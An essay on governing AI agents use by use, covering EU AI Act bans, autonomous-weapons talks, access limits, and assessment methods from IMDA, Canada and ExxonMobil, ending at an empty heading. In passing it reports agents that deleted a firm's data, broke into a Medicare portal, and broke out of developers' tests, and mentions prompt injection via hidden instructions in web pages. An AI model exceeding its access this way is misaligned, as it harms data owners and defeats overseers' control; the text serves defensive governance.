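A use case is one system doing one job, for stated people, in a stated setting, with stated authority. If any of these five things changes, the result is a new use case, even if the model stays the same. Suppose a hospital builds three agents on one language model:

| Job | Authority | Result of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Draft the canteen's food order | Prepare an order, which the cook sends | The cook corrects it, or the canteen has too many carrots |
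| Sort messages that patients send to the emergency department | Decide which messages a nurse reads first | Someone having a heart attack may wait for hours |
| Renew repeat prescriptions | Send them to the pharmacy without approval | A patient may take the wrong dose for a month |

If the model gets one decision in 200 wrong in all three jobs, a canteen that orders 50 items a week gets a wrong item about once a month. The second agent, with 20 urgent messages a day, puts one in the wrong pile every ten days. The third, with 300 prescriptions a day, sends out three wrong ones every two days. Only the canteen could accept this error rate. Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025), in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, make the same point about invented facts, which a company might tolerate in marketing copy but not in legal work.

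How finely to divide uses is less obvious. If nobody reads the routine messages between midnight and six, a message wrongly sorted as routine does more harm at night than by day, so the night shift is arguably a separate use. A reasonable rule is to treat two deployments as one use if the same mistake would do about as much harm to the same sort of people and someone would be equally likely to catch it.

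### The argument for judging uses separately

The case for assessing each use has five steps:

1. The harm a mistake does depends on the setting, the system's authority and the people affected.
2. Deployers choose these things, and they choose differently for the same model.
3. So nobody can work out the risk from the model alone.
4. A ban on all autonomous systems would give up safe and valuable uses, and permission for all of them would allow dangerous ones.
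5. So somebody who knows the setting should judge each use before it begins.

Medicine has assessed drugs use by use for decades. Thalidomide, a sedative that doctors in many countries gave to pregnant women around 1960, caused severe deformities in thousands of children. In 1998 the FDA approved it for a painful complication of leprosy, with strict precautions against pregnancy. A permanent ban would have harmed leprosy patients, and general approval would have put more babies at risk.

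The argument is weakest at its first and last steps. Some dangers depend very little on the setting, such as a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon. And even if uses differ, a government could sort them into broad classes and write one rule for each class instead of judging every use.

### Forbidding some uses outright

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned eight practices since February 2025. They include manipulating people by exploiting their age, disability or poverty in ways that cause serious harm, and building face-recognition databases by collecting photographs indiscriminately from the internet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amends the Act, adds bans on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The new bans apply from 2 December 2026,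 according to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

Even a ban has to define the use it covers. The EU's AI Act prohibits employers from using AI to infer their staff's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a call centre can't use software to detect anger in its employees' voices, but this ban doesn't stop it from using the same software on its customers.

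Bans are clear and leave companies little room to talk themselves into an exception. Their main drawback is that lawmakers have to anticipate the harm or act after it has spread. The EU's original AI Act did not explicitly ban "nudification" apps, and the EU added a ban only after they had become widespread.

Governments have spent more than ten years discussing whether to ban some autonomous weapons, mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on especially harmful arms. The treaty's expert group adopted its latest report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. The draft of that report would prohibit weapons if nobody can anticipate and limit their effects in an attack as the law of war requires. It also calls for human judgement and control.

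The treaty's members met in Geneva in November and agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument within two years, leaving open whether it will be legally binding. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them (Reuters, *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*). Any one of the treaty's 128 members can block a decision (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). In October, 163 states had supported a UN resolution calling for negotiations (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty*, 2026).

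In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposes prohibiting autonomous weapons that people's presence can trigger, and allowing others to strike only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. A civilian bus is a lawful target while it carries soldiers, but a few hours later it may be carrying schoolchildren. A tank doesn't change in this way, so a weapon that attacks tanks is much less likely to hit something the law protects.

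Russia and the United States argue that existing law is enough, ThePrint reported in March 2026. That law already requires a kind of case-by-case assessment. Under Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, member states must check whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. But the government that wants the weapon carries out the check, usually in secret. A ban is better when almost no version of a use is acceptable and the assessors have strong reasons to approve it. Weapons aimed at people fit this description by the ICRC's account, which finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which they wouldn't pose a significant risk of breaking the law of war.

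The ICRC also points out that states banned blinding lasers before armies used them widely. This precedent is encouraging but not very close, because armies lost little by giving up blinding lasers, whereas drones are now central to several wars.

### Keeping agents to low-risk tasks

In May 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, gave simpler advice. Their joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, recommends using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. It also advises organisations to consider other solutions, such as dropping a process that isn't worth doing.

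Limiting an agent's access matters more than limiting its tasks. The agents that deleted PocketOS's data and got into Australia's Medicare portal had tasks that sounded low-risk, but they could access far more than those tasks required.

Somebody still has to decide which tasks are low-risk, so the advice doesn't remove the need to assess uses. The agencies also recommend classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and requiring human approval for high-impact ones. An organisation that strictly followed the low-risk rule would seldom need that approval, except to guard against its own misjudgements.

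The rule also has a drawback in cases like the hospital's emergency inbox. If nurses read messages in the order they arrive and are four hours behind, every urgent patient waits four hours. An agent that moves 199 of 200 urgent messages to the top would help nearly all of these patients, even though the task is not low-risk. The agencies' rule is a sensible default for most organisations in 2026, but a hospital that has compared the agent with its current delays may have good reason to depart from it.

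### Rules that follow the model or its developer

A model that could guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus would be a threat even in a homework helper, because anyone with a pupil's account could ask it for help. The school's assessor would check for wrong answers and leaks of pupils' data, but wouldn't have the skill or equipment to test for this ability.

Capability thresholds address such dangers by tying safeguards to what a model can do in any use. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* set two thresholds. A model reached the "High" level if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, such as thousands of deaths, and the "Critical" level if it could open up new routes. OpenAI committed to having sufficient safeguards before releasing a High model and during the development of a Critical one.

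Thresholds are a poor guide to most other harms. The benefits system MiDAS had almost none of the capabilities that thresholds measure, yet it falsely accused tens of thousands of people of fraud. Safeguards that apply to every use can also block legitimate work, such as a hospital's security staff using a model to look for weaknesses in their own network. And a company that sets its own thresholds can change them.

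In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan instead propose regulating the largest developers as companies. The rules would apply because of a company's characteristics, such as high spending on AI research, rather than the features of one model. They argue that the computing power used to train a model is an unreliable measure of its danger, and that some risks depend on how a company behaves before it releases anything, such as how well it protects a model from theft. A spending trigger would also exempt small firms.

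Recent incidents support the concern that assessing each use can miss some risks. The Hugging Face attack, the Medicare breach and the break-ins by Anthropic's models all happened during developers' own tests, so no outside deployer could have assessed them. A developer could treat each test as a use, since a test also has a job, a setting and a certain level of authority, and ask what the agents would do if their isolation failed. But developers have no obligation to ask this unless somebody supervises them.

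| Approach | Would it have covered PocketOS? | Would it have covered the Hugging Face attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing each use | Yes, if the assessor had checked which keys the agent could find | Only if OpenAI had assessed its own test as a use |
| Outright bans | No | No |
| Low-risk tasks and narrow access | Yes, through the limit on access | Yes, if applied to tests |
| Capability thresholds | Probably not | Yes, if the safeguards applied inside the company |
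| Regulating the developer | Hardly, because the mistake lay in the deployer's and host's systems | Yes |

Ball and Ramakrishnan focus on the most advanced developers, and supervising OpenAI closely wouldn't settle whether a hospital should let an agent renew prescriptions. Their proposal and assessing each use mostly cover different dangers, so a government could adopt both.

### How the EU's AI Act relies on purpose

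The AI Act combines several of these approaches. Apart from its outright bans, it applies its strictest duties to high-risk systems, most of which it classifies by intended purpose. A system's intended purpose is the use, including the conditions of use, that the provider (roughly, the developer) describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. A system is generally high-risk if its purpose is listed in Annex III. The National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples. A system is also high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, such as a lift, that needs an outside check under other EU laws.

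Annex III includes the triage of emergency patients, so it would probably cover the hospital's message sorter. The company that sells it would have to:

- identify the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in normal use and in foreseeable misuse
- reduce those risks, and judge whether the residual risk is acceptable
- design the system so that people can oversee it and remain aware of automation bias
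- keep this assessment up to date for as long as the system is in use.

The hospital would have to assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. If it is a public hospital, it must also carry out a fundamental-rights impact assessment before first using the system. The assessment describes how and how often the hospital will use the system, which patients it will affect, how it could harm them, who will oversee it and what the hospital will do if something goes wrong. The hospital then sends the results to the national authority. Most private companies are exempt from the assessment unless they provide public services or use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance.

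Dividing the work this way makes sense because the company can test how often the sorter makes mistakes but can't know that nobody reads routine messages at night. The weakness is that much depends on what the provider says its system is for. If a company sold the sorter as a "message organiser" and the hospital used it for triage, the hospital would become the provider under Article 25 and take on the provider's duties, possibly without realising it. Providers may also conclude that a system on the list isn't high-risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. They must document their reasons, and the authorities can ask to see them.

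Under the recitals of the 2026 amendment, an AI system has a safety function only if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. The amendment's new ban on sexual images also covers a system whose provider never meant it to make them, if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider hasn't taken reasonable precautions. The ban's wording is harder to avoid than a test that relies on the provider's description, and lawmakers could apply it to other uses that companies foresee but leave out of their product descriptions.

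Providers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, have separate duties that don't depend on how the models are used. They must document their models for the companies that build on them. Under the Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations is presumed to pose a systemic risk, and its provider must test it for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025. The amendment also gives the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility, with some exceptions, for supervising systems that developers build on their own models.

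The EU postponed the duties for Annex III uses, including the fundamental-rights assessment, from August 2026 to December 2027. It says the technical standards and the national bodies that will check compliance were not ready in time. A hospital that starts using a message sorter in early 2027 will therefore not yet have to meet these duties.

### Agents without a fixed job

A company that gives every employee the same AI assistant may not know what they will use it for. One person may have it tidy a spreadsheet while another has it rank job applicants. CERRE is unsure who is responsible in such cases, and the underlying problem is that nobody can assess a use before it exists.

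Doctors create a similar problem when they prescribe a drug for a condition it isn't approved for. In *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians*, Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford (2006) estimated that about 21% of prescriptions for common drugs in the United States were for unapproved uses, and that 73% of those had little or no scientific support. Approving drugs for specific uses evidently doesn't keep doctors to those uses. But it does give them a tested starting point, and regulators can still act against a company that advertises a drug for an unapproved use.

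A deployer can deal with part of the problem by assessing the assistant's permissions instead of what people will ask it to do. An assistant that can read a shared calendar but can't open personnel files or send email outside the company can do only limited harm, whatever the request. The deployer can require a separate assessment before anyone adds a permission.

However, limiting what an assistant can access doesn't control what people use it for. An employee can paste 50 CVs into the assistant and have it rank them without any special permission. The company has to forbid this in its policies, watch for it and offer a better way to do the job. Data protection law, which requires organisations to state why they collect personal data, may face similar difficulties. Inside Global Tech reports that in July 2026 France's data protection authority published an exploratory note on how agents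 could strain the EU's rules.

### Too many uses to assess

Khoo and Foo work for GovTech, the Singaporean government's technology agency, and would have to put such a system into practice. They and Lee accept detailed assessments of each agent as an interim measure but call them "unsustainable in the long run". If an organisation has 300 agents and each assessment takes ten working days, assessing them all takes 3,000 working days, or a year's work for about 14 people.

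Khoo and colleagues propose that organisations keep one register of risks, arranged by what agents can do. They list 13 abilities, including running code, searching the internet, making payments and publishing official statements. They call these "capabilities", meaning actions the agent can carry out on its own with the tools it has, so the term is closer in meaning to "authority". The register links each ability to known risks and each risk to recommended safeguards. Developers tick off what their agent can do, and a central team checks the answers.

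They try this on two invented agents. One searches the web and writes research reports, and 38 of the register's risks apply to it. After considering how likely and how serious each would be in this use, they keep ten, which call for 17 safeguards. For the other agent, which builds and runs simple web apps, they start with 48 risks and keep 25, partly because the imaginary company in that example is more cautious.

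Each use still needs its own assessment under this method, because narrowing 38 risks to ten depends on the setting, the data and the people affected. But assessors don't have to rediscover for every agent that web pages can contain hidden instructions. The examples are hypothetical, and Khoo and colleagues leave testing whether the register has the right risks and safeguards to future work. They also warn that combinations of abilities can create new risks. Their 13 abilities make 78 pairs, and a register arranged by single abilities could miss the risks of an agent that is allowed to both read confidential files and search the web.

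Sorting uses by risk saves more time. If 240 of the 300 agents need half a day each, 50 need three days and ten need 20 days, the total falls to 470 days, or about two people's work. This depends on the quick check spotting the ten dangerous agents, so the organisation should fully reassess a random sample of the others.

### Authority that grows after approval

The Five Eyes guidance describes a hypothetical organisation that uses an agent to approve purchases and write to suppliers. To avoid delays, the organisation gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and checks these permissions only when the agent starts work. Other agents gradually come to rely on its output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and changes contracts and approves payments through it. The records look normal because the trusted agent appears to have done everything.

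Something similar happened with MCAS, a program on Boeing's 737 MAX that could push the plane's nose down without the pilots asking. According to The Seattle Times' *Flawed analysis, failed oversight* (2019), Boeing's safety analysis assumed that MCAS could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. After test flights Boeing raised this limit to 2.5 degrees, about four times what the analysis had assumed. Some engineers at the US regulator learned of the change only after the first of two crashes, which together killed 346 people.

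The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend checking an agent's permission at every request, preventing agents from changing their own permissions, and widening access in stages as evidence accumulates. An organisation could also make each approval expire, so that the agent loses access after, say, 90 days unless someone renews it. These measures work well for permissions, which software can list, but less well for trust, because no setting changes when staff or other agents stop questioning what the purchasing agent tells them. Later reviewers therefore have to check who now relies on the agent as well as what it may do.

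### Small decisions that add up

Uses that are each acceptable can be unacceptable together. The economist Alfred Kahn described the general problem in *The Tyranny of Small Decisions* (1966). His town, Ithaca, New York, had lost its passenger railway because travellers usually preferred to drive or fly, and took the train mainly in bad weather. Each choice was sensible, but together they left the railway without enough income to continue. Residents might have paid to keep it if asked, but nobody ever had to decide whether the town should have a railway.

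Suppose landlords use screening software that wrongly rejects one good tenant in 20. If a good tenant applies for three flats and the landlords use different programs whose errors are unrelated, the chance of three wrongful rejections is 1 in 8,000. If all three use the same program and it makes the same error each time, the chance is 1 in 20. Someone assessing any one landlord would find the same 5% error rate in either case. In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Bommasani, Creel and colleagues found in experiments that systems trained on the same data were more likely to fail the same individuals.

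Assessing one German petrol station's pricing software on its own would not have shown why profit margins rose. The gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear would be a much larger example of the same problem.

Individual deployers often can't find out how many others use the same system. EU law addresses the same difficulty with building projects by requiring authorities to consider a project's effects together with those of existing and approved projects. AI would need a similar rule, and a public register of uses would help. The AI Act provides for one that covers many high-risk systems, though the amendment reduces what providers must enter about systems they have judged not to be high-risk. Even a complete register would only show the pattern of use, so somebody must also have the power to limit total use.

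### Competitors who skip it and assessors who tick boxes

A company that assesses its agents carefully may lose business to one that doesn't. Whether a company gains by skipping an assessment depends largely on who bears the losses. Suppose an assessment costs 20,000 dollars and reduces the chance of a 500,000-dollar loss from 10% to 4%. It prevents 30,000 dollars of losses on average, so a company that would bear the whole loss should pay for it. If customers would bear four-fifths of the loss, the assessment saves the company only 6,000 dollars on average, and the company does better to skip it.

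Companies therefore have good reason to assess agents that handle their own money, and much less reason to assess software that rejects tenants. Laws that apply to every competitor reduce the advantage of skipping an assessment, and so does liability, by making the company bear more of the harm. Neither works well when the competitor is abroad, or in a war.

A legal duty may also produce paperwork without much thought. Since 2023, New York City has required employers to publish an independent bias audit if they use certain hiring or promotion software. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues checked 391 employers and found that 18 had published an audit and 13 had posted the required notice to applicants. The others may not have broken the law, because employers decide for themselves whether their software plays a large enough part in the decision to count. That discretion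 is a weakness, and the AI Act has a similar one because it lets providers decide that a listed system isn't high-risk.

An assessment is harder to fake if it contains a prediction that can turn out to be wrong. Suppose the hospital writes that the sorting agent will misplace no more than one urgent message in 200, and that a nurse will find each misplaced message within 30 minutes. Anyone can compare this with the records three months later, whereas "Staff will monitor the system" commits the hospital to very little. The hospital should also name the person who may withdraw the agent if the prediction fails, and choose someone whose budget doesn't depend on keeping it.

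## How to assess a use and set its level of autonomy

An online shop considering an AI agent to handle refund requests has to decide whether it needs an agent, which refunds the agent may pay without human approval, and who will take it out of service if it performs badly. No standard procedure exists for these decisions, but Singapore's IMDA, the Canadian government and ExxonMobil have each published a method, and their steps overlap.

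### Describing the use and listing its actions

The assessor starts by writing down the job, the system, the people, the setting and the authority. For a shop's refund agent, the assessor might write that it reads requests from the shop's own customers, compares each with the order and the returns policy, and then either pays up to $500 to the customer's card or refuses and offers to pass the request to a member of staff. "The agent handles refunds" would leave out most of these details. Writing them down helps the assessor notice open questions, such as who reads the passed-on requests at weekends.

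The assessor then asks whether a simpler tool would do. IMDA points out that fixed, rule-based workflows suit some jobs better than agents do. A one-line rule can refund any returned item that the warehouse has scanned within 30 days of delivery, and nothing the customer writes can change the outcome. A rule can still be bad, as MiDAS was, but staff can read it and check every case it covers. The shop may need a language model only for requests that take some judgement, such as a complaint about a damaged parcel. Suppose it gets 10,000 of these a month.

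For these requests, the assessor lists everything the agent could do and judges each action separately:

| Action | Possible harm | Likelihood | Can the shop undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read orders and messages | The agent reveals another customer's address | Low, if it can open only the order in question | No |
| Pay a refund | The shop loses the price of the item | About 2 in 100 | Seldom, because few customers send money back |
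| Refuse a refund | A customer loses money the shop owes | Unknown until someone checks the refusals | Yes, if the customer can reach a person |
| Write to the customer | The agent makes a promise the shop must honour, as Air Canada's chatbot did | Low | No |

IMDA's framework lists factors that help to fill in such a table. The severity of a mistake depends on how much error the field tolerates, how many business processes rely on the agent, and whether it can reach sensitive data or outside systems. It also depends on whether the agent can change things or only read them, and whether staff can reverse the changes, as they can with a rescheduled meeting but not with an email sent to another company. Mistakes become more likely when the agent has more autonomy, harder tasks or more contact with outside material, when several agents work together, and when a supplier runs the agent and the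 deployer can't see much of what it does. Access to outside systems affects both severity and likelihood because it allows leaks and prompt injection.

IMDA does not score these factors or set a cut-off, so two assessors could agree on every factor and still make different decisions. However, neither could use a score to disguise a weak argument.

The error rate of 2 in 100 also applies only if customers aren't trying to cause errors. A fraudster who finds a story that the agent believes can reuse it and tell others. IMDA therefore recommends threat modelling, in which the assessor works out step by step how an attacker could misuse the system, and taint tracing, which tracks where untrusted text can go inside it. In the shop's case, the customer's message is untrusted, and it goes straight to the model that decides whether to pay.

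### Choosing limits and deciding who is responsible

The assessor next chooses a limit for each action. IMDA advises that an agent should never have wider permissions than the person it works for. The shop's payment system could allow refunds only to the card that paid for the order, and never for more than the order's price. The system would then block the refund if a stranger persuaded the agent to send money to a new account. By default, the drug company MSD confines agents that come with a supplier's software to that software, because they may not have been tested across several companies' systems.

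A limit can also divide a job between AI agents and staff. Bank of Singapore has to establish how its wealthy clients got their money. Its agents extract figures from tax returns and property documents and draft a memo, but they start only when a set procedure triggers them. Staff check the figures partway through and approve the memo at the end. The draft may contain mistakes, but the agents have no authority to accept a client.

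The assessor should describe in specific terms the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after these steps. GovTech's *For AI Developers* works through the example of an agent that checks facts for government staff. The team considered 35 risks, kept six as relevant, and chose safeguards for those. It then named three problems that the safeguards wouldn't fully solve, one of which was that the agent might trust a poor source on a specialised subject. The team's answer was to try the agent in a few fields first and have experts check its results.

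IMDA leaves each organisation to judge whether its residual risk is tolerable. That is reasonable for refunds the agent grants by mistake, since the shop would lose its own money, but less reasonable for refunds it wrongly refuses, because the shop would be accepting a risk on its customers' behalf.

Someone must then take responsibility for the decision. PwC Singapore splits the work for an agent that drafts reports. The owner of the use case confirms that the business needs it and remains accountable for responsible use, a risk team advises on controls, the technical team builds and monitors the agent, and specialists approve each text. Few people could do all of this well, but when four parties share the work, each may assume that another has caught a problem. One named person should sign the decision to run the agent, and that person must be free to refuse. They can also refuse a single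 action, so the shop might let the agent pay refunds but not write to customers in its own words.

### How Dayos sorts its IT tickets

Dayos, which sells automation software to businesses, had an agent take over its own IT help desk. In IMDA's account, the company first scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

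| Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests, questions about progress | Acts without an engineer; the employee who asked confirms the result, and a reviewer regularly checks a sample |
| 30% | Correcting accounting categories, diagnosing failed connections between programs | Finds the probable cause and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve |
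| 10% | Releasing software to live systems, changing security settings or permissions | Nothing |

The same agent therefore has three levels of autonomy, depending on the ticket. A single level for the whole help desk would be less useful, because either engineers would have to approve password resets or the agent would be free to change security settings. Dayos says the switch took 45 days and saves $121,000 a year in software licences, but it doesn't say how often the agent makes mistakes.

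Some of Dayos's sorting is questionable. It rates password resets as low in severity and fully reversible, which is true only if the person asking is really the employee. The 2023 cyberattack on the casino company MGM Resorts, which cost it about $100 million, reportedly began with a call to its IT help desk. Asking an impostor to confirm that the reset worked wouldn't expose him, and a second reset wouldn't undo what he had read in the meantime. The top and bottom rows are also hard to separate, since granting an access request usually means changing a permission. Dayos's three questions don't cover who is asking or how likely a mistake is, and both belong in the list of actions.

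### Canada's questionnaire

Canada's federal departments must complete a questionnaire before they use software to make or support decisions about people. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, in its May 2026 version, has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about safeguards, worth up to 77. A department that earns at least 80% of the safeguard points deducts 15% from its risk score. The final score, as a percentage of 169, places the system in one of four levels, which determines the department's duties. Staff fill in the questionnaire when they start designing the system and again before launch, and the department publishes the final answers.

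The duties in this table come from the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* reports that a June 2025 amendment strengthened the rules on transparency, senior officials' accountability, and testing.

| Level | Score | Expert review | Who may make the final decision | Who must approve the system |
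|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | None | The system | Nobody in particular |
| II | 26–50% | At least one expert | The system | Nobody in particular |
| III | 51–75% | At least one expert | Only a person | The department's most senior official |
| IV | 76–100% | At least two experts | Only a person | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

This method improves on IMDA's because a department can't decide for itself what a high score requires, and outsiders can read the answers and object. In one published example, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, a system that helps prioritise claims scored 30 points on an earlier version of the questionnaire. That made it Level I, so the department didn't need a review or a notice to claimants.

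But because of how the points are weighted, a harmful system can end up at Level II, where no person has to make the final decision. The section on a system's impact on people is worth at most 52 points, and the question about the type of decision is worth 8. A system with the worst possible answers to both would score 60 points, or 36%. To reach a higher level, it would need about 25 more points on matters such as its data and its algorithm. Most harmful systems would probably score those points, because they tend to use a lot of personal information, but a simple program that needs little data might not.

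The safeguards can also lower the level. A system with 95 risk points scores 56%, which is Level III. If the department earns 62 of the 77 safeguard points, the score falls to about 81 points, or 48%, which is Level II. Good record-keeping and consultation could therefore remove the requirement for a person to make the final decision. Staff who don't know the answer to a question are instructed to choose the option with the lowest score, so a department that knows little about its system may get a lower level than one that has studied it.

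### Why ExxonMobil runs two agents below their ability

Canada's levels determine whether a person must make the final decision but say little about an agent that takes many smaller actions along the way. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, describe how their employer, ExxonMobil, sets an agent's autonomy directly. The company grades what an agent is able to do from C1 to C5, and separately grades what it may do from A1 to A5:

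- At A1, the agent does a single task when a person calls on it.
- At A2, it gives advice, and people carry out every action.
- At A3, it acts under supervision, and its actions need approval, a way to reverse them or some other means of limiting the harm.
- At A4, people set the goal and the limits, and the agent works without step-by-step supervision, even if some actions are irreversible.
- At A5, people set policies, and the agent runs an operation within them.

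An agent's ability sets the highest level of autonomy it can have, so a C3 agent can't go above A3. Reviewers then ask whether the risk at a given level is acceptable and choose a lower level if it isn't. If the risk is unacceptable even at A1, the company should redesign the system instead of using it.

One of the company's agents repairs gaps in the data from drilling sensors. When asked, it finds the gaps, searches the logs for the cause and starts a job to fill in the missing data. Its component agents are each C3, but ExxonMobil rates the whole agent C4 because together the components can pursue a goal that none could reach alone. The agent runs at A3. A person approves consequential actions because an unsupervised repair job could corrupt other systems that use the data. The company doesn't restrict the agent further because staff can check the repaired data against reliable records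 and reverse a bad repair. Zheng and colleagues would also accept A2, with people carrying out the repairs until the company has more confidence in the agent.

The other agent answers questions from engineers at oil and gas wells, who have to review about 20,000 field reports a year. It searches the reports, reads technical drawings and calculates equipment sizes. ExxonMobil rates it C3 but runs it at A2, so it only gives advice. There are no outside records to check its conclusions against, the right interpretation often depends on an engineer's experience, and a wrong choice of equipment can't be undone once the equipment is down the well.

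The second agent has less autonomy than the first because its work is harder for staff to check and undo, not because of its lower ability. A stronger model could raise its ability to C4, and all the arguments for keeping it at A2 would still hold. Companies are therefore mistaken to give an agent more autonomy just because a better model comes out.

Running an agent at A2 still leaves some risk because, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge, poor advice can make people's decisions worse. They leave the central question of whether a risk is acceptable to the company's existing questionnaires, which they don't reproduce. They also give no record of the two agents' mistakes. Their ceiling seems too strict for simple machines, since it would limit a thermostat to A1, where it could act only when someone called on it. In its favour, the ceiling would have kept Michigan from letting MiDAS decide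 fraud cases alone.

### What a single score leaves out

An organisation with hundreds of agents will want a quicker method than ExxonMobil's discussion of each one. Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, score an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, such as autonomy, the reversibility of its actions and the sensitivity of its data. Under their rules, a single 3 makes an agent high-risk, so that an average can't hide a serious danger. For example, an agent with ten 1s and two 2s has the same average as one with eleven 1s and a 3 for irreversible actions, but only the second gets the strictest controls. The average never changes the result, because an agent counts as low-risk only if all twelve scores are 1.

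The drawback is that the method rates few agents as low-risk. Liu and colleagues score seven types of agent as examples, and rate four as high-risk and none as low-risk. Anything that faces the public gets a 3 for the scale of possible harm, so a chatbot that gives a museum's opening hours would be in the same class as a surgical robot. Liu and colleagues respond that no number of safe features should offset a dangerous one, and that strictness will produce better products in the long run. But an organisation that rates most of its agents as high-risk would need another method to decide which to examine first.

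The scores also depend on who gives them, as Liu and colleagues admit. They give their example agent that makes purchases and payments a 1 for its authority to act, though their own definitions reserve that score for agents that only read or advise. It should get a 3 for full authority to carry out transactions, which would make it high-risk instead of medium. As published, it ranks below a tool that only advises doctors or bankers, which is high-risk because of its sensitive data.

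GovTech's fact-checking example uses a different calculation. It multiplies the impact of each risk by its likelihood and keeps the risks that score above 9. This removes trivial risks but also rare disasters. A risk with an impact of 5 and a likelihood of 1 scores only 5, so a team that followed the rule mechanically would drop it.

*AURA*, a scoring system by Satta Chiris and Mishra (2025), in *AURA*, averages the risks but adds a warning. Each dimension of risk gets a score s between 0 and 1 and a weight u, and the overall score is

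100 × (sum of u × s) ÷ (sum of u)

Suppose an action has ten equally weighted dimensions, nine scoring 0.1 and one scoring 1. The overall score is 19 out of 100, and under the researchers' sample thresholds an agent could take any action that scores below 30 without asking. But they also measure how unevenly the risk is spread by multiplying the standard deviation of the scores by 200. The result here is 54, so anyone who checked it would notice the one dangerous dimension. The researchers recommend a targeted review in such cases, but a company that applied only the thresholds would skip it.

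These scores can help an organisation choose which agents to examine first, but not decide what to do about them, because agents with the same total could need different changes, such as a spending cap, a narrower permission or a different tool.

### The refund agent in dollars

The shop can go further than a score because it knows what its agent's mistakes cost. The agent handles 10,000 refunds a month and gets 200 wrong, which costs the shop $12,000. Suppose a reviewer takes three minutes to check a refund, which costs $1.50, and reviewers prevent 70% of the losses.

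If reviewers check every refund, the shop pays $15,000 for 500 hours of work and still loses $3,600. The total of $18,600 is $6,600 more than it would lose with no review. Even perfect reviewers wouldn't be worth the money, because their work costs more than all the mistakes combined.

The largest 500 refunds are different. Mistakes in them cost $4,000 of the $12,000, so the average expected loss is $8 on each of these refunds and only 84 cents on each of the others. A check is worthwhile when

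catch rate × expected loss > cost of the check

which gives $5.60 against $1.50 for the large refunds and 59 cents against $1.50 for the rest. Checking only the large ones costs $750 and prevents $2,800 of losses. The total is $9,950, the lowest of the three. The saving depends on reviewers who pay attention. If they caught 14% of the losses, roughly the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused, the total would be $12,190 and the shop would do better with no review.

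The calculation so far covers only ordinary mistakes. Suppose there is also a 1% chance each month of a runaway, in which a fault makes the agent keep repeating the same refunds until someone notices, and that a runaway costs $2 million. This adds an average of $20,000 to the monthly cost. Reviewers wouldn't prevent it, because they would have approved each refund before the agent repeated it, much as Knight Capital's customers had placed real orders before its router repeated them.

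A hard daily cap would limit the damage. If the average refund is $60, the agent pays out about $20,000 on a normal day. The shop can set its payment system to stop the agent once it has paid out $50,000 in a day, and to keep it stopped until a person has looked into the cause. A runaway then costs at most $50,000, or an average of $500 a month.

| Review | Total before runaways | With runaways, no cap | With runaways and the cap |
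|---|---|---|---|
| None | $12,000 | $32,000 | $12,500 |
| Every refund | $18,600 | $38,600 | $19,100 |
| The 500 largest | $9,950 | $29,950 | $10,450 |

The cap saves $19,500 a month, and reviewing the largest refunds saves $2,050. An agent with a cap and no reviewers costs less than any arrangement without a cap. If the shop can afford only one safeguard, it should choose the cap.

The 1% is a guess, and the shop will have little evidence for a better figure before a runaway happens. But even if the chance is only 0.1%, the cap saves $1,950 a month on average, which would soon cover the cost of a simple setting in the payment system. The average also understates the danger to a small business that couldn't survive a $2 million loss, because a 1% monthly chance means about a 45% chance of at least one runaway over five years.

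The cap has drawbacks too. It will stop the agent on unusually busy days, such as those in the week after Christmas, so somebody must be available to restart it. It won't catch a fault that wastes $5,000 a day. It must also be connected to the system that sends the money, unlike Knight's limit, which wasn't connected to the system that placed its orders.

The $12,000 also excludes the losses of customers who are wrongly refused refunds. If the agent turns down 100 honest requests for $60 each, the shop keeps $6,000 it owes customers, which appears as a gain in its accounts. A shop that adjusts its agent to minimise its own losses will therefore tend to make it refuse too many requests. The assessor should record wrongful refusals separately and ask customers as well as the finance department how the agent performs.

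### An agent that stops welfare payments

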